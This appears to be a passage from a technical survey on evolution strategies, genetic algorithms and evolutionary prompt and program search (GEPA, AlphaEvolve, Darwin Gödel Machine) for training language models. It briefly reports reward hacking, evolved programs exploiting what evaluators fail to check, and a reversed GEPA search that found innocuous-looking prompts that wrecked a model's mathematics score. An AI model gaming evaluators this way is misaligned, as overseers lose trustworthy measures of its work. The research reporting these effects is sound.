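The formula multiplies each noise vector by its score, averages the products, and divides by σ. With the raw scores, this gives (62, 88)/4/0.1 = (155, 220), which is far too large and has the wrong sign for the second weight. As in the policy-gradient example with scores of 10 and 11, this happens because every score contains about 50 points unrelated to the noise. These points don't cancel because the four noise vectors don't add up to zero.

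Subtracting the mean score removes most of the error. The estimate becomes (12, −12)/4/0.1 = (30, −30), which has the right signs and roughly the right size. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the estimate's expected value because ε has a mean of zero, so E[F(θ)·ε] = 0.

### Mirrored sampling, normalisation and shared seeds

Salimans and colleagues reduce the noise further with mirrored sampling, which tests every ε together with −ε. If copies 3 and 4 use (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), the mirror images of copies 1 and 2, they score 48 and 44. The score differences within the two pairs are 4 and 12, which give an estimate of exactly (40, −20). The estimate is exact only because the score is linear here and the two directions happen to be perpendicular and of the right length. Two directions can't span the weight space of a network with millions of weights. Mirroring also uses two evaluations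 for each direction.

Implementations also rescale the scores. Salimans and colleagues replace each score with its rank in the population, while more recent work on language models uses z-scores, as *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) points out. Ranks limit the effect of outliers. If copy 2 had a lucky run and scored 5,600 instead of 56, it would still only rank first. Salimans and colleagues found that ranking also made ES less likely to get stuck in a poor solution early in training.

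Z-scores apply GRPO's advantage formula to copies of the model instead of responses. In the example, the standard deviation is 4.24 and the z-scores are +0.47, +1.41, −0.94 and −0.94. The update is

θ ← θ + α·(1/N)·Σ_i Z_i·ε_i,

where the learning rate α absorbs the division by σ. With α = 0.05, the weights move to (0.535, −0.235), and the score rises from 50 to about 52.

Z-scores also fix the length of the step, so the scores determine only its direction. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a model with d weights, the length is very close to α·√(d/N) whatever the scores are. This can harm training in very small populations. With two copies, the z-scores are always +1 and −1 unless there is a tie, so the weights move as far when one copy solves one more problem than the other as when it solves fifty more. In *Reward-Aware Population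 Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with right-or-wrong scores and only two copies. The models collapsed or got worse with normalisation and improved without it. Cho and Han conclude that some failures of small populations come from the implementation, though they don't claim that two copies are always enough.

Shared random seeds make ES easy to spread over many machines. A random-number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so a machine that has the other machines' seeds can reconstruct their noise. Each machine scores its own copy and sends out only the score. Every machine then rebuilds all the noise vectors and computes the same update. A policy-gradient worker would have to send a whole gradient, which is 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes per weight.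 Salimans and colleagues used up to 1,440 workers. To save time, each worker took slices from one large block of stored random numbers, so the noise was not strictly independent between updates, but this caused no problems in practice.

Workers whose episodes end early must wait for the slowest one. Salimans and colleagues limited the waiting by capping episode length. A cap of twice the average length keeps the processors busy at least half the time.

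Another problem was that noise in the weights doesn't always produce varied behaviour. On some Atari games, the perturbed networks tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues solved this with virtual batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of reference inputs. This makes the network more sensitive to small differences between images, so the perturbed networks take a wider range of actions.

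### Averaging all the copies, averaging the best, or keeping the winners

The update above uses every copy, and it moves the weights away from copies with below-average scores. Algorithms of this type are natural evolution strategies.

Canonical ES, which dates from the 1970s, averages only the best-scoring copies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used it to train Atari networks with 1.7 million weights. In each iteration they scored 798 copies and took a weighted average of the best 50 as the new policy. The best copy contributed 8.2% of this average, the tenth-best 3.4% and the fiftieth 0.02%. If the two-weight example used this rule with the best two copies, copy 2 would contribute 80% and copy 1 20%, and the new weights would be (0.60, −0.26). Canonical ES has no separate learning rate, because σ and the ranking determine the step.

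Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared canonical ES with their own version of Salimans and colleagues' algorithm in 24 pairs of runs on eight games. After the longer training time, canonical ES was significantly better in 9 pairs and worse in 7. Discarding the low scorers therefore made little overall difference, although the best number of copies to keep varied by game.

Genetic algorithms copy and perturb the highest-scoring networks instead of averaging. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) evolved a population of 1,000 Atari networks, each with over 4 million weights. The highest-scoring networks became parents, and each child was a copy of a randomly chosen parent with fresh noise added. The best network also survived unchanged. In the two-weight example with two parents, the next generation would contain copy 2 itself and several noisy versions of copies 1 and 2.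 Many genetic algorithms also combine the weights of two parents, but Such and colleagues left this out for simplicity.

Under this rule, a mediocre network can become the champion after one lucky episode. Such and colleagues therefore ran each generation's ten best networks for 30 more episodes before choosing the one to preserve. They also found that a list of seeds taking up a few thousand bytes can replace a network's millions of weights, because the weights depend only on the seed for their starting values and the seeds for the mutations of the network's ancestors. They reserve the term "gradient-free" for genetic algorithms, because ES estimates a gradient.

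A genetic algorithm improves only when some child beats the current best network. ES can improve without such a child, as Dailey and colleagues showed by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on 4×4 Sudoku and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Each update used 30 perturbed copies of the model. Partway through training, the share of copies that outscored their parent fell to about zero, yet the parent kept improving for most of the 500 updates. The same happened with another language model and a small image classifier.

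ES can learn from copies that all score below the parent because it compares them with each other. Dailey and colleagues took 300 noise directions and tested each at several sizes. Directions that did relatively well with large noise tended to do relatively well with small noise too, even when every copy with large noise scored below the parent. The ranking was therefore useful for choosing which way to move, and ES takes a much smaller step than the noise it tests with.

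Averaging the directions also helped. In a separate run, Dailey and colleagues followed only the best of the 30 directions and shortened the step to the length of a normal ES update. The model improved, but clearly less than when they averaged all 30.

When Dailey and colleagues cut the noise σ from 0.001 to 0.00025 or 0.0001, the model learned much less, even though smaller noise produces more copies that beat their parent. Tiny changes in the weights flip individual answers erratically, and with small noise these flips hide the differences between good and bad directions.

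### CMA-ES and its covariance matrix

The methods so far add the same amount of noise to every weight. This is inefficient if the score is very sensitive to some weights and hardly affected by others, because noise small enough for the sensitive weights barely tests the rest. Covariance Matrix Adaptation ES (CMA-ES), the best-known evolution strategy, learns the shape of the noise as it goes. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, gives the sampling rule as

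z = m + σ·y, with y drawn from a bell curve with covariance matrix C,

where m is the current centre. For n weights, C is an n × n table that records how strongly to vary each weight and which weights to vary together. After each generation, CMA-ES moves m to a weighted average of the best samples and stretches C along directions that recently produced good ones. If the score has the shape of a long, narrow ridge, the cloud of samples becomes long and narrow too. On a quadratic function, C approximates the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which is also what quasi-Newton optimisers estimate.

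The table becomes far too big when the network is large. For the 1.7-million-weight Atari network, it would have 2.9 trillion entries and take up nearly 12 terabytes at four bytes each. Drawing one sample also takes on the order of n² operations for n weights. *An Evolutionary Algorithm of Linear complexity* (2019) concludes from similar figures that CMA-ES is impractical for deep networks.

Even with enough memory to store C, the algorithm would still have to learn its entries from scores. Hansen's default learning rates for C shrink roughly as 1/n², so with millions of weights the matrix would hardly change during a training run. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had a milder form of this problem when they tried to adapt a single number, σ. It barely moved in the thousand or so updates they could run, so they kept it fixed.

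Some variants reduce computation by storing less than the full matrix C. One keeps only the diagonal of C, so it learns a separate noise level for each weight but no relationships between weights. Its computation grows in proportion to n, according to *Training Diverse High-Dimensional Controllers by Scaling Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2022). Another, from *Limited-Memory Matrix Adaptation for Large Scale Black-box Optimization* (2017), represents the matrix with a small number of directions and reduces the computation per sample to order n·log n. For language models, researchers have mostly applied full CMA-ES to very small parts, such as 325 weights in a model's last layer.

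### Fitting ES to language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, were the first to use ES successfully on all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Their algorithm is the z-score update given above. They left out mirrored sampling, ranks, virtual batch normalisation and optimisers such as Adam to show that the basic method was enough. In all their Countdown experiments they used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005.

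Memory was the main practical obstacle. Thirty noise vectors for a 7-billion-weight model would fill 420 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Qiu and colleagues store only the random seeds that generate the noise, and they change the model's weights in place instead of making a second copy. For each layer in turn, the program generates the noise, adds it to the weights and discards it. After scoring the perturbed model, it regenerates the same noise from the seed and subtracts it. It also adds the final update one layer and one seed at a time. Beyond the memory needed to run the model, a process needs only enough for one layer's noise. Backpropagation would also need room for gradients and for the intermediate results of every layer.

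The copies use greedy decoding, so they always pick the most likely next token. If they sampled tokens instead, as language models normally do, two copies might get different scores by chance alone. With greedy decoding, any difference in score between two copies on the same problems comes from their weights.

Earlier ES experiments on much smaller networks often used populations of 10,000 or more. A population of 30 seems to be enough here because a pretrained model tolerates large random changes to its weights. But each copy still has to answer many problems to get a reliable score. Dailey and colleagues had 30 copies answer 800 problems each, so a single update required 24,000 responses.

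### EGGROLL

Graphics processors run language models efficiently by loading a weight matrix from memory once and using it for many responses. If ES perturbs the matrix differently for every response, the processor spends most of its time moving data instead of computing. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by having each perturbed copy of the model answer many prompts, which limits how many copies they can test.

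Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, solve it by giving the noise a simple structure. Their algorithm, EGGROLL, perturbs an m × n weight matrix M with

E = A·Bᵀ/√r,

where A is a random m × r matrix, B is a random n × r matrix, and the rank r is small, often 1. The noise then takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 2,000 times fewer.

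The computation also becomes cheaper. For an input vector u, the perturbed layer computes

u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)·(uB)Aᵀ.

The larger computation, uMᵀ, uses the same matrix for every copy, so the processor can handle all the copies together. The second part is different for each copy but needs only two small multiplications. Sarkar and colleagues report that this made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of weights when the population was large. EGGROLL reached up to 91% of the speed at which the same hardware can generate text without training. It could give every response its own perturbation, and the population exceeded a million in one experiment that trained a small, integer-only language model.

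Each perturbation has a low rank, but the update doesn't, because it sums many different perturbations. For an m × n weight matrix, N perturbations of rank r give an update whose rank is the smallest of N·r, m and n. The update had full rank in all of Sarkar and colleagues' main experiments. LoRA, by contrast, restricts the final change in the weights to a low rank.

EGGROLL scores a copy on a batch of questions by subtracting the population's average score on each question from the copy's own score, then dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch. The original GRPO uses a separate standard deviation for each question, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. EGGROLL gives these questions no extra weight.

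EGGROLL uses an approximation. The factor ε/σ in the ES formula is correct for bell-curve noise, but A·Bᵀ doesn't follow a bell curve when r is small. Sarkar and colleagues proved that the resulting error shrinks as 1/r. They also proved that even with r = 1, the error disappears as the network grows, provided the noise is small enough and the score is smooth enough.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, analyzed EGGROLL at the ranks and noise sizes that developers use. On average, EGGROLL follows a filtered gradient of the blurred score. The filter weakens some directions more than others and can rotate the update. They constructed a function of four weights for which rank-1 EGGROLL moves away from a maximum that it should settle on, while rank-2 EGGROLL settles there. The error disappears at every rank on quadratic functions, so it matters only if the score is clearly not quadratic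 over the distance covered by the noise.

This doesn't seem to happen much in practice. In two small blocks of a Qwen model, the average EGGROLL direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the true gradient at every rank tested, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, rank-1 noise also gives only 0.098% more variance than ordinary ES. Raising the rank from 1 to 8 did not reliably improve results in complete training runs, and it made each update take 12–25% longer. Noise size mattered far more than rank. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, increasing σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average score by 70–100%.

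Kaya and Hashemi also found a way to reduce noise with less compute. The released version of EGGROLL uses mirrored pairs, which cancel anything the two copies have in common, such as the difficulty of the questions. Their variant, LOO-ROLL, tests each direction once and subtracts the average score of all the other copies. This is the leave-one-out baseline that Liu and colleagues found to be implicit in GRPO, and it needs no extra evaluations. For the same number of evaluations, LOO-ROLL can test twice as many directions, and its squared error was about 50% lower.

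The lower error did not in itself lead to better models. When both methods made the same number of updates, with the same number of evaluations per update, their results were statistically indistinguishable in 13 of 14 settings. LOO-ROLL did better when it used the savings to make more updates. In about 29 hours of training, a 14-billion-weight model completed 523 updates instead of 200 and scored 52.8% instead of 44.7% on 500 MATH questions. At equal training time, LOO-ROLL was significantly better in 11 of the 14 settings, or 9 after correction for multiple tests, and significantly worse in none.

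### Does ES optimise a point or a neighbourhood?

ES maximises the average score of the noisy copies, not the score of the policy at their centre. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argue that this distinguishes it from finite differences, which uses tiny changes to estimate the slope at one point. ES should therefore tend to find weights that still work after a random disturbance. Qiu and colleagues use the same argument to explain why ES might be less prone to reward hacking than policy gradients.

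Lehman and colleagues first illustrated the difference with functions of two weights. One function is a hill whose top has been replaced by a hole, where the score drops to its lowest value, zero. With σ = 0.16, ES places its centre in the middle of the hole because most of the copies then land on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, it stops at the edge of the hole, as finite differences do. On other functions, large noise lets ES cross a flat gap that stops finite differences (σ = 0.18) but prevents it from following a narrowing path to the highest scores (σ = 0.12).

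They then tested a simulated humanoid robot learning to walk, controlled by a network with about 167,000 weights. They trained ten networks with ES, ten with a genetic algorithm and ten with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO, and stopped when the networks scored about 6,000. They made 1,000 noisy versions of each network with σ = 0.02 and ran each version 100 times. They measured robustness as the median score of the noisy versions divided by the score of the original. The ES networks were significantly more robust than the others (p < 0.01), even when the genetic algorithm's networks were perturbed only with the noise they had evolved with, which was about nine times smaller.

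The experiment shows that ES networks end up in a different kind of region of weight space from other networks with equal scores. The test favours ES, however, because σ = 0.02 was also the noise used to train the ES networks. TRPO never adds noise to the weights, yet its networks were more robust than those of the genetic algorithm, which does. Noise during training is therefore not enough to produce robustness. The difference seems to be that ES averages over the noisy copies, while a genetic algorithm selects the best.

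Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, replied that ES and finite differences become nearly equivalent in large networks. With two weights, noise vectors vary greatly in length. With 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, nearly all have a length close to 8.2, with a standard deviation of 0.014. The perturbed copies therefore form a thin shell around the centre, where the two methods give almost the same estimate.

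This proof concerns finite differences with steps as large as those of ES, whereas Lehman and colleagues meant tiny steps. Raisbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate matches the slope at the centre only if σ is also small. Lehman and colleagues agree that ES behaves like finite differences when σ is small, so the two groups disagree about whether σ is small in practice. Raisbeck and colleagues suspect that it is, and that ES works because it approximates the ordinary gradient.

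Sarkar and colleagues made the condition more precise by proving that, as the number of weights d grows, ES converges to the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. For 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, and the σ of 0.001 that Qiu and colleagues used is about 80 times larger. The theorem applies in the limit and gives no threshold for a particular model, but the experiments of Dailey and colleagues show that noise of this size is not negligible. Late in their Sudoku training, the noisy copies scored several standard deviations below the parent, so the average score around the parent was well below the parent's own score.

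A large difference in scores doesn't necessarily mean a large difference in direction. If the score curves downwards by the same amount everywhere, blurring lowers it equally at every point and leaves the slope unchanged. The expansion that Kaya and Hashemi derive makes this exact. To leading order, ES with ordinary bell-curve noise follows

∇F + (σ²/2)·∇(ΔF),

where ΔF is the sum of the second derivatives, a measure of total curvature. The extra term pushes ES away from sharp peaks, but only where the curvature changes from place to place. This would explain how the copies in the Sudoku experiment could all score badly and still indicate a good direction for the parent.

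It is less clear that ES steers language models towards robust weights. In the experiments of Dailey and colleagues, noise hardly changed the original model's average score, but it lowered the score noticeably after 100 updates and more after 500. ES training thus made the model more sensitive to noise, although the original model solved few puzzles, so its score could not fall far.

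## Evolving prompts and programs instead of weights

Evolutionary search can also modify a prompt or a program, without retraining any weights. A language model writes the mutations, usually after reading a record of what went wrong. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea to Evolution through Large Models, a 2023 method that used a language model trained on code to mutate programs.

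### One cycle of the search

Suppose the coding agent starts with the prompt "Fix the bug described in the report." One cycle might go like this:

1. The search chooses a parent from the prompts it has kept so far. At the start there is only one.
2. The agent tries three bug reports with that prompt and scores 0, 1 and 0.
3. A second language model, the reflection model, receives the prompt, the three trajectories, the scores and the test errors. In both failures the agent changed a function's arguments without updating the code that calls it, so the reflection model adds an instruction to find every caller first.
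4. The agent tries the same three reports with the new prompt and scores 1, 1 and 0.
5. The new prompt did better than its parent, so the search keeps it. Otherwise the search would discard it.

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) follows this cycle. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared it directly with GRPO in *GEPA*. Like a genetic algorithm, GEPA keeps the winning candidates instead of averaging candidates, because there is no way to average two sets of instructions.

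Three problems are a weak test because, if an agent solves each one half the time whatever the prompt, a useless edit will still outscore its parent in about 34% of trials. When a prompt passes, GEPA therefore scores it on a larger validation set, and at the end it returns the prompt with the highest average score on that set. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) warns that methods without such a check can keep text that distracts the model, and that their results vary a lot between benchmarks.

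The validation scores also determine which prompts become parents. Suppose prompt A solves validation problems 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 3 and 4, and prompt C solves 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A solves both of those problems and problem 3 as well. It keeps B, despite B's lower average, because no other prompt solves problem 4. A is among the best prompts on three problems and B on two, so GEPA chooses A as the next parent with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the search always edited the prompt with the best average. The simpler rule tended to use its budget on failed attempts to improve one early success.

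### What the trajectory adds to the score

A trajectory and its error messages can show where an attempt failed, which a pass/fail score cannot. GEPA's reflection model uses them to do credit assignment in words, attributing the failure to a particular instruction or to a missing one, and rewrites the prompt accordingly. GEPA still uses the scores to choose which edits to keep.

Agrawal and colleagues also provided feedback with details that a score leaves out. For HotpotQA, where a system must search Wikipedia for several documents to answer a question, the feedback listed the documents the system still had to find. For IFBench, which tests whether a system follows precise instructions, the feedback listed the constraints the response had met and those it had broken.

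The original prompt for one HotpotQA module contained little more than an instruction to write a search query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA's version is dozens of lines long and includes an explanation that the second search should find what the first one missed, along with examples. In one example, the summary covers the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, so the model should search for the region.

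GEPA therefore learns from more than a whole-trajectory score. GRPO could not use any of this text, so comparing the two methods tests the effect of richer information as well as a different optimiser.

### GEPA and GRPO on the same six tasks

Agrawal and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The tasks were HotpotQA, IFBench, HoVer (finding the documents needed to check a claim), PUPA (using an untrusted outside model without leaking personal information) and two sets of mathematics problems. They gave GRPO 24,000 rollouts per task.

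| Task | Starting score | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, but most of its average lead of 6 points came from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two retrieval tasks. GRPO scored clearly higher on AIME, a mathematics competition. On LiveBench-Math, GEPA's lead of 0.7 points is less than one question on a test of about 123. Agrawal and colleagues describe special text feedback for the other four tasks but not for the two mathematics tasks, which may partly explain GEPA's weaker results there. Mathematical reasoning may also be harder to improve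 with instructions.

The paper's best-known figure, that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO ran for 24,000. This compares GEPA's rollouts up to its best result with GRPO's full run, on a task where GRPO finished below its starting score. Over complete runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average. It used most of those for validation, and needed only 79 to 737 training rollouts to reach its best results.

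### How fair the comparison was

GRPO may have been poorly set up. Agrawal and colleagues tried several learning rates, KL strengths and gradient limits by hand, but each training step used only four problems with twelve responses each. They also report accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If those 20 steps are training steps, the 500-step run updated the weights only 25 times.

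The training sets were small too, with 150 problems for HotpotQA and 45 for AIME. Small sets suit a method that can turn one failure into a general rule. GRPO used its full budget by making 160 attempts per HotpotQA problem.

Using LoRA add-ons instead of full training was probably less of a handicap. Agrawal and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer.

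A bare starting prompt also leaves a lot for a prompt optimiser to fix. *ESPO* (2026) started several optimisers from deliberately bad prompts, including one that told the model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. The bad prompts averaged 31% over seven datasets. The paper's own reflective optimiser raised this to 75%, but much of a gain like this comes from undoing the bad start.

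A large gain on a mathematics test may come mostly from formatting answers correctly. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 500 MATH questions from 85.2% to 90.8%. The evolved prompt included instructions to write only the final answer after the reasoning and to follow details of format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. Answers that had nearly matched the reference then matched it exactly. The result comes from a single optimisation run, so another run might gain more or less.

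Rollout counts understate a method's total computation because they leave out calls to the reflection model. *P^2O* (2026), a method that combines GEPA with GRPO, counts these calls toward the rollout budget and gives plain GRPO the same total budget.

### What happened with larger budgets

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking when they trained the weights for longer. The team, which included GEPA's first author, Agrawal, again used Qwen3-8B, with 256 rollouts per step and a policy-gradient method related to GRPO.

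| Task | Starting model | GEPA alone | Policy gradient alone | Both, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO (predicting a program's output) | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 43.7% |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% | 22.9% |

The CodeIO results come from step 1,100, after about 280,000 rollouts. GRPO's entire rollout budget in the 2025 comparison would have covered fewer than 94 of these steps. The tasks and the training method also differ, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

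Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether a better starting prompt would improve policy-gradient training. They evolved a prompt with GEPA, froze it and then trained the weights. The final scores were 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, almost the same as without the evolved prompt. Long training apparently built whatever the prompt had supplied into the weights.

Evolving the prompt during training did help. The interleaved method, which runs GEPA again every six weight updates, matched the policy gradient's best scores on CodeIO and HoVer-hard with 51% fewer rollouts, even counting those GEPA used.

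The interleaved method helped most on a path-finding puzzle that the starting model almost never solved. With so few successes, the policy gradient stayed near zero for about 250 steps. Text feedback showed where each path went wrong, so GEPA could improve the prompt before the model had many successes. The interleaved method began to score around step 50, and the policy gradient could then use those successes to update the weights.

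Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, found a similar trade-off with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as GEPA, but in two of the three environments no evolved prompt fully matched it. GEPA also used reflection models much stronger than the Qwen model, which gave it a source of knowledge that reinforcement learning lacked.

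Adapting the prompt has an advantage over training weights when experience is scarce. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a stream of 21 to 44 related tasks, such as bugs in one code repository. They put records of earlier attempts into the prompt, without using GEPA. This raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, a bigger gain than GRPO achieved alone, and adding GRPO brought it to 51.6%. Together, these results support the claim that GEPA learns quickly, but not a general claim that evolving prompts beats training weights.

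### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, evolves programs. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve samples earlier programs from a database and prompts a language model to write a modification. The evaluator runs the new program, and the database keeps it if it works and scores well. The database also preserves variety, for example by keeping separate populations or the best programs of different lengths and complexities (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

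GEPA looks for instructions that will work on new problems, whereas AlphaEvolve usually looks for the best answer to one hard problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) cites work that used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to problems such as the travelling salesman problem.

Building the evaluator takes a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and adjusting the scoring until AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions. Some evolved programs exploit whatever the evaluator fails to check.

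Several open-source systems now use the same approach. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves the code of a coding agent, including its tools and the way it organises its work. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code and scores the result on programming tasks. It then adds working versions to the archive and discards the rest. The system raised the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, from 20% to 50% without changing the weights of the underlying language model.

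The agent could not edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive. Hyperagents, a 2026 successor, also lets the system change the procedure that produces the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

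### Informed edits and random noise

The noise in ES doesn't depend on how earlier attempts failed, so even one update can take many trials. In Dailey and colleagues' experiments, one ES update took about six times as many responses as an average complete GEPA run. A reflection model can propose a useful edit after three attempts because it has already learned a lot about programming, search engines and how tasks usually go wrong. If it misidentifies the cause of a failure or hasn't learned how to fix it, the search may never try the right edit.

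The search space is also far smaller, since a prompt may have a thousand characters while a model has billions of weights. A person can also read and edit a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll cut one evolved prompt from 742 characters to 208, and its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. Prompts can also work across models whose weight updates are not interchangeable. The prompts that GEPA evolved for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9 points on the same six tasks.

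Readable text can still have unpredictable effects. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmless-looking prompts that made a model fail. One of the prompts they found added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction. It cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

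When the weights are fixed, a prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has, and it must fit in the model's context window. In one experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, a model that followed instructions poorly improved from 20.0% to 47.2% on mathematics, and almost all of the gain came from training the weights.

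## Long episodes against many parameters

Policy gradients and evolution strategies (ES) both estimate the slope of the average score from noisy trials. The noise in a policy gradient depends on the number of steps, because it samples an action at each one, while the noise in ES depends on the number of weights, because it samples a number for each weight. According to theory from 2017 and 2019, ES is therefore better suited to long tasks with small networks, and policy gradients to short tasks with large ones. Language models have long episodes and billions of weights, yet ES can train them with 30 perturbed copies per update. This seems to work because most directions in weight space hardly affect the score.

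### The argument that long episodes favour ES

Salimans and colleagues argued that a policy gradient gets noisier as episodes get longer and that ES doesn't. Both estimates multiply a score by the gradient of a log-probability. If no single action has much influence on the score, these two factors are nearly independent, and the variance of their product is roughly the product of their variances:

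- Policy gradient: Var[R] · Var[Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t)]
- ES: Var[R] · Var[ε/σ]

Suppose also that both methods explore equally, so that Var[R] is the same. The policy gradient sums one term for each of the H actions, and if the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of the sum grows roughly in proportion to H. The noise vector ε doesn't depend on H, so ES should have the advantage once episodes are long enough. This comparison assumes plain REINFORCE with a good baseline, without discounting or a value function.

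The terms are uncorrelated because ∇log π_θ averages to zero over the next action, whatever has happened so far. The same identity keeps baselines from adding bias. But the terms can differ a lot in size. For a choice between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the derivative of log π_θ with respect to the log-odds has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when p is 99%. A language model assigns many of its tokens a probability near 1, so the noise should grow more slowly than the token count.

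Equal exploration is a more doubtful assumption because the developer chooses σ. A small σ makes the copies behave almost alike, which lowers Var[R] but raises Var[ε/σ]. The ES formula also leaves out the number of weights, d. Since ε has one entry per weight, the total variance of ε/σ is d/σ².

Salimans and colleagues acknowledge that discounting and value functions shorten the effective length of an episode but may introduce bias. They recommend ES when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value function is available. Many agents in 2017 did not meet the last condition because they relied on value functions. The recommendation fits GRPO better, since it has no value function.

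Salimans and colleagues also tested the claim on the Atari game Pong. Atari agents usually choose an action once every few frames. The researchers varied this interval from one to four frames, which changes the number of decisions in a game by up to a factor of four. ES learned about equally fast at each interval and converged in around 100 updates. This suggests that ES is insensitive to the number of decisions, but they tested only one game and a small range, and they did not run a policy gradient for comparison.

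### Upper bounds for noise in weights and noise in actions

Vemula and colleagues derived bounds that include both the number of steps and the number of weights. They asked how many samples a learner needs to reach a point where the score is nearly flat, in the sense that ‖∇J‖², the squared length of the gradient, is at most ε on average. (Here ε is the target accuracy, not the noise.)

- With noise in the weights, it needs at most on the order of d²/ε³ samples.
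- With noise in the actions, it needs at most on the order of p²H⁴/ε⁴ samples.

Here d is the number of weights, H is the number of steps in an episode, and p is how many numbers make up one action, such as six for a robot with six motors. The weight-noise bound depends on d but not H, while the other bound depends on H but not d. The weight-noise bound is smaller when d is less than pH²/√ε. For p = 1, H = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds are equal at 10 million weights.

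Both bounds are upper bounds with the constants left out, so that figure isn't a prediction. A method may need far fewer samples than its upper bound, so a larger bound doesn't prove that a method is slower. Vemula and colleagues point out that lower bounds for this kind of problem were still open. They cite one relevant result, by Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht, which shows that a dependence on H is unavoidable with action noise when the task is to control a linear system with quadratic costs.

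The bounds also describe two different estimators. The weight-noise method scores a mirrored pair of policies. The action-noise method perturbs one randomly chosen action per episode and takes a single score, because in a random environment the agent can't return to the same state to try the opposite perturbation. Both analyses assume a smooth score whose total size doesn't grow with H. The action-noise analysis also assumes that actions can vary continuously, which tokens can't.

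Vemula and colleagues first isolated the effect of the number of weights by using one-step tasks. In one, a network with 21,840 weights named handwritten digits, and its only feedback was whether each guess was right. REINFORCE did better than Augmented Random Search, a weight-noise method similar to ES. In a regression task, adding inputs, and therefore weights, slowed the weight-noise method but not the action-noise methods.

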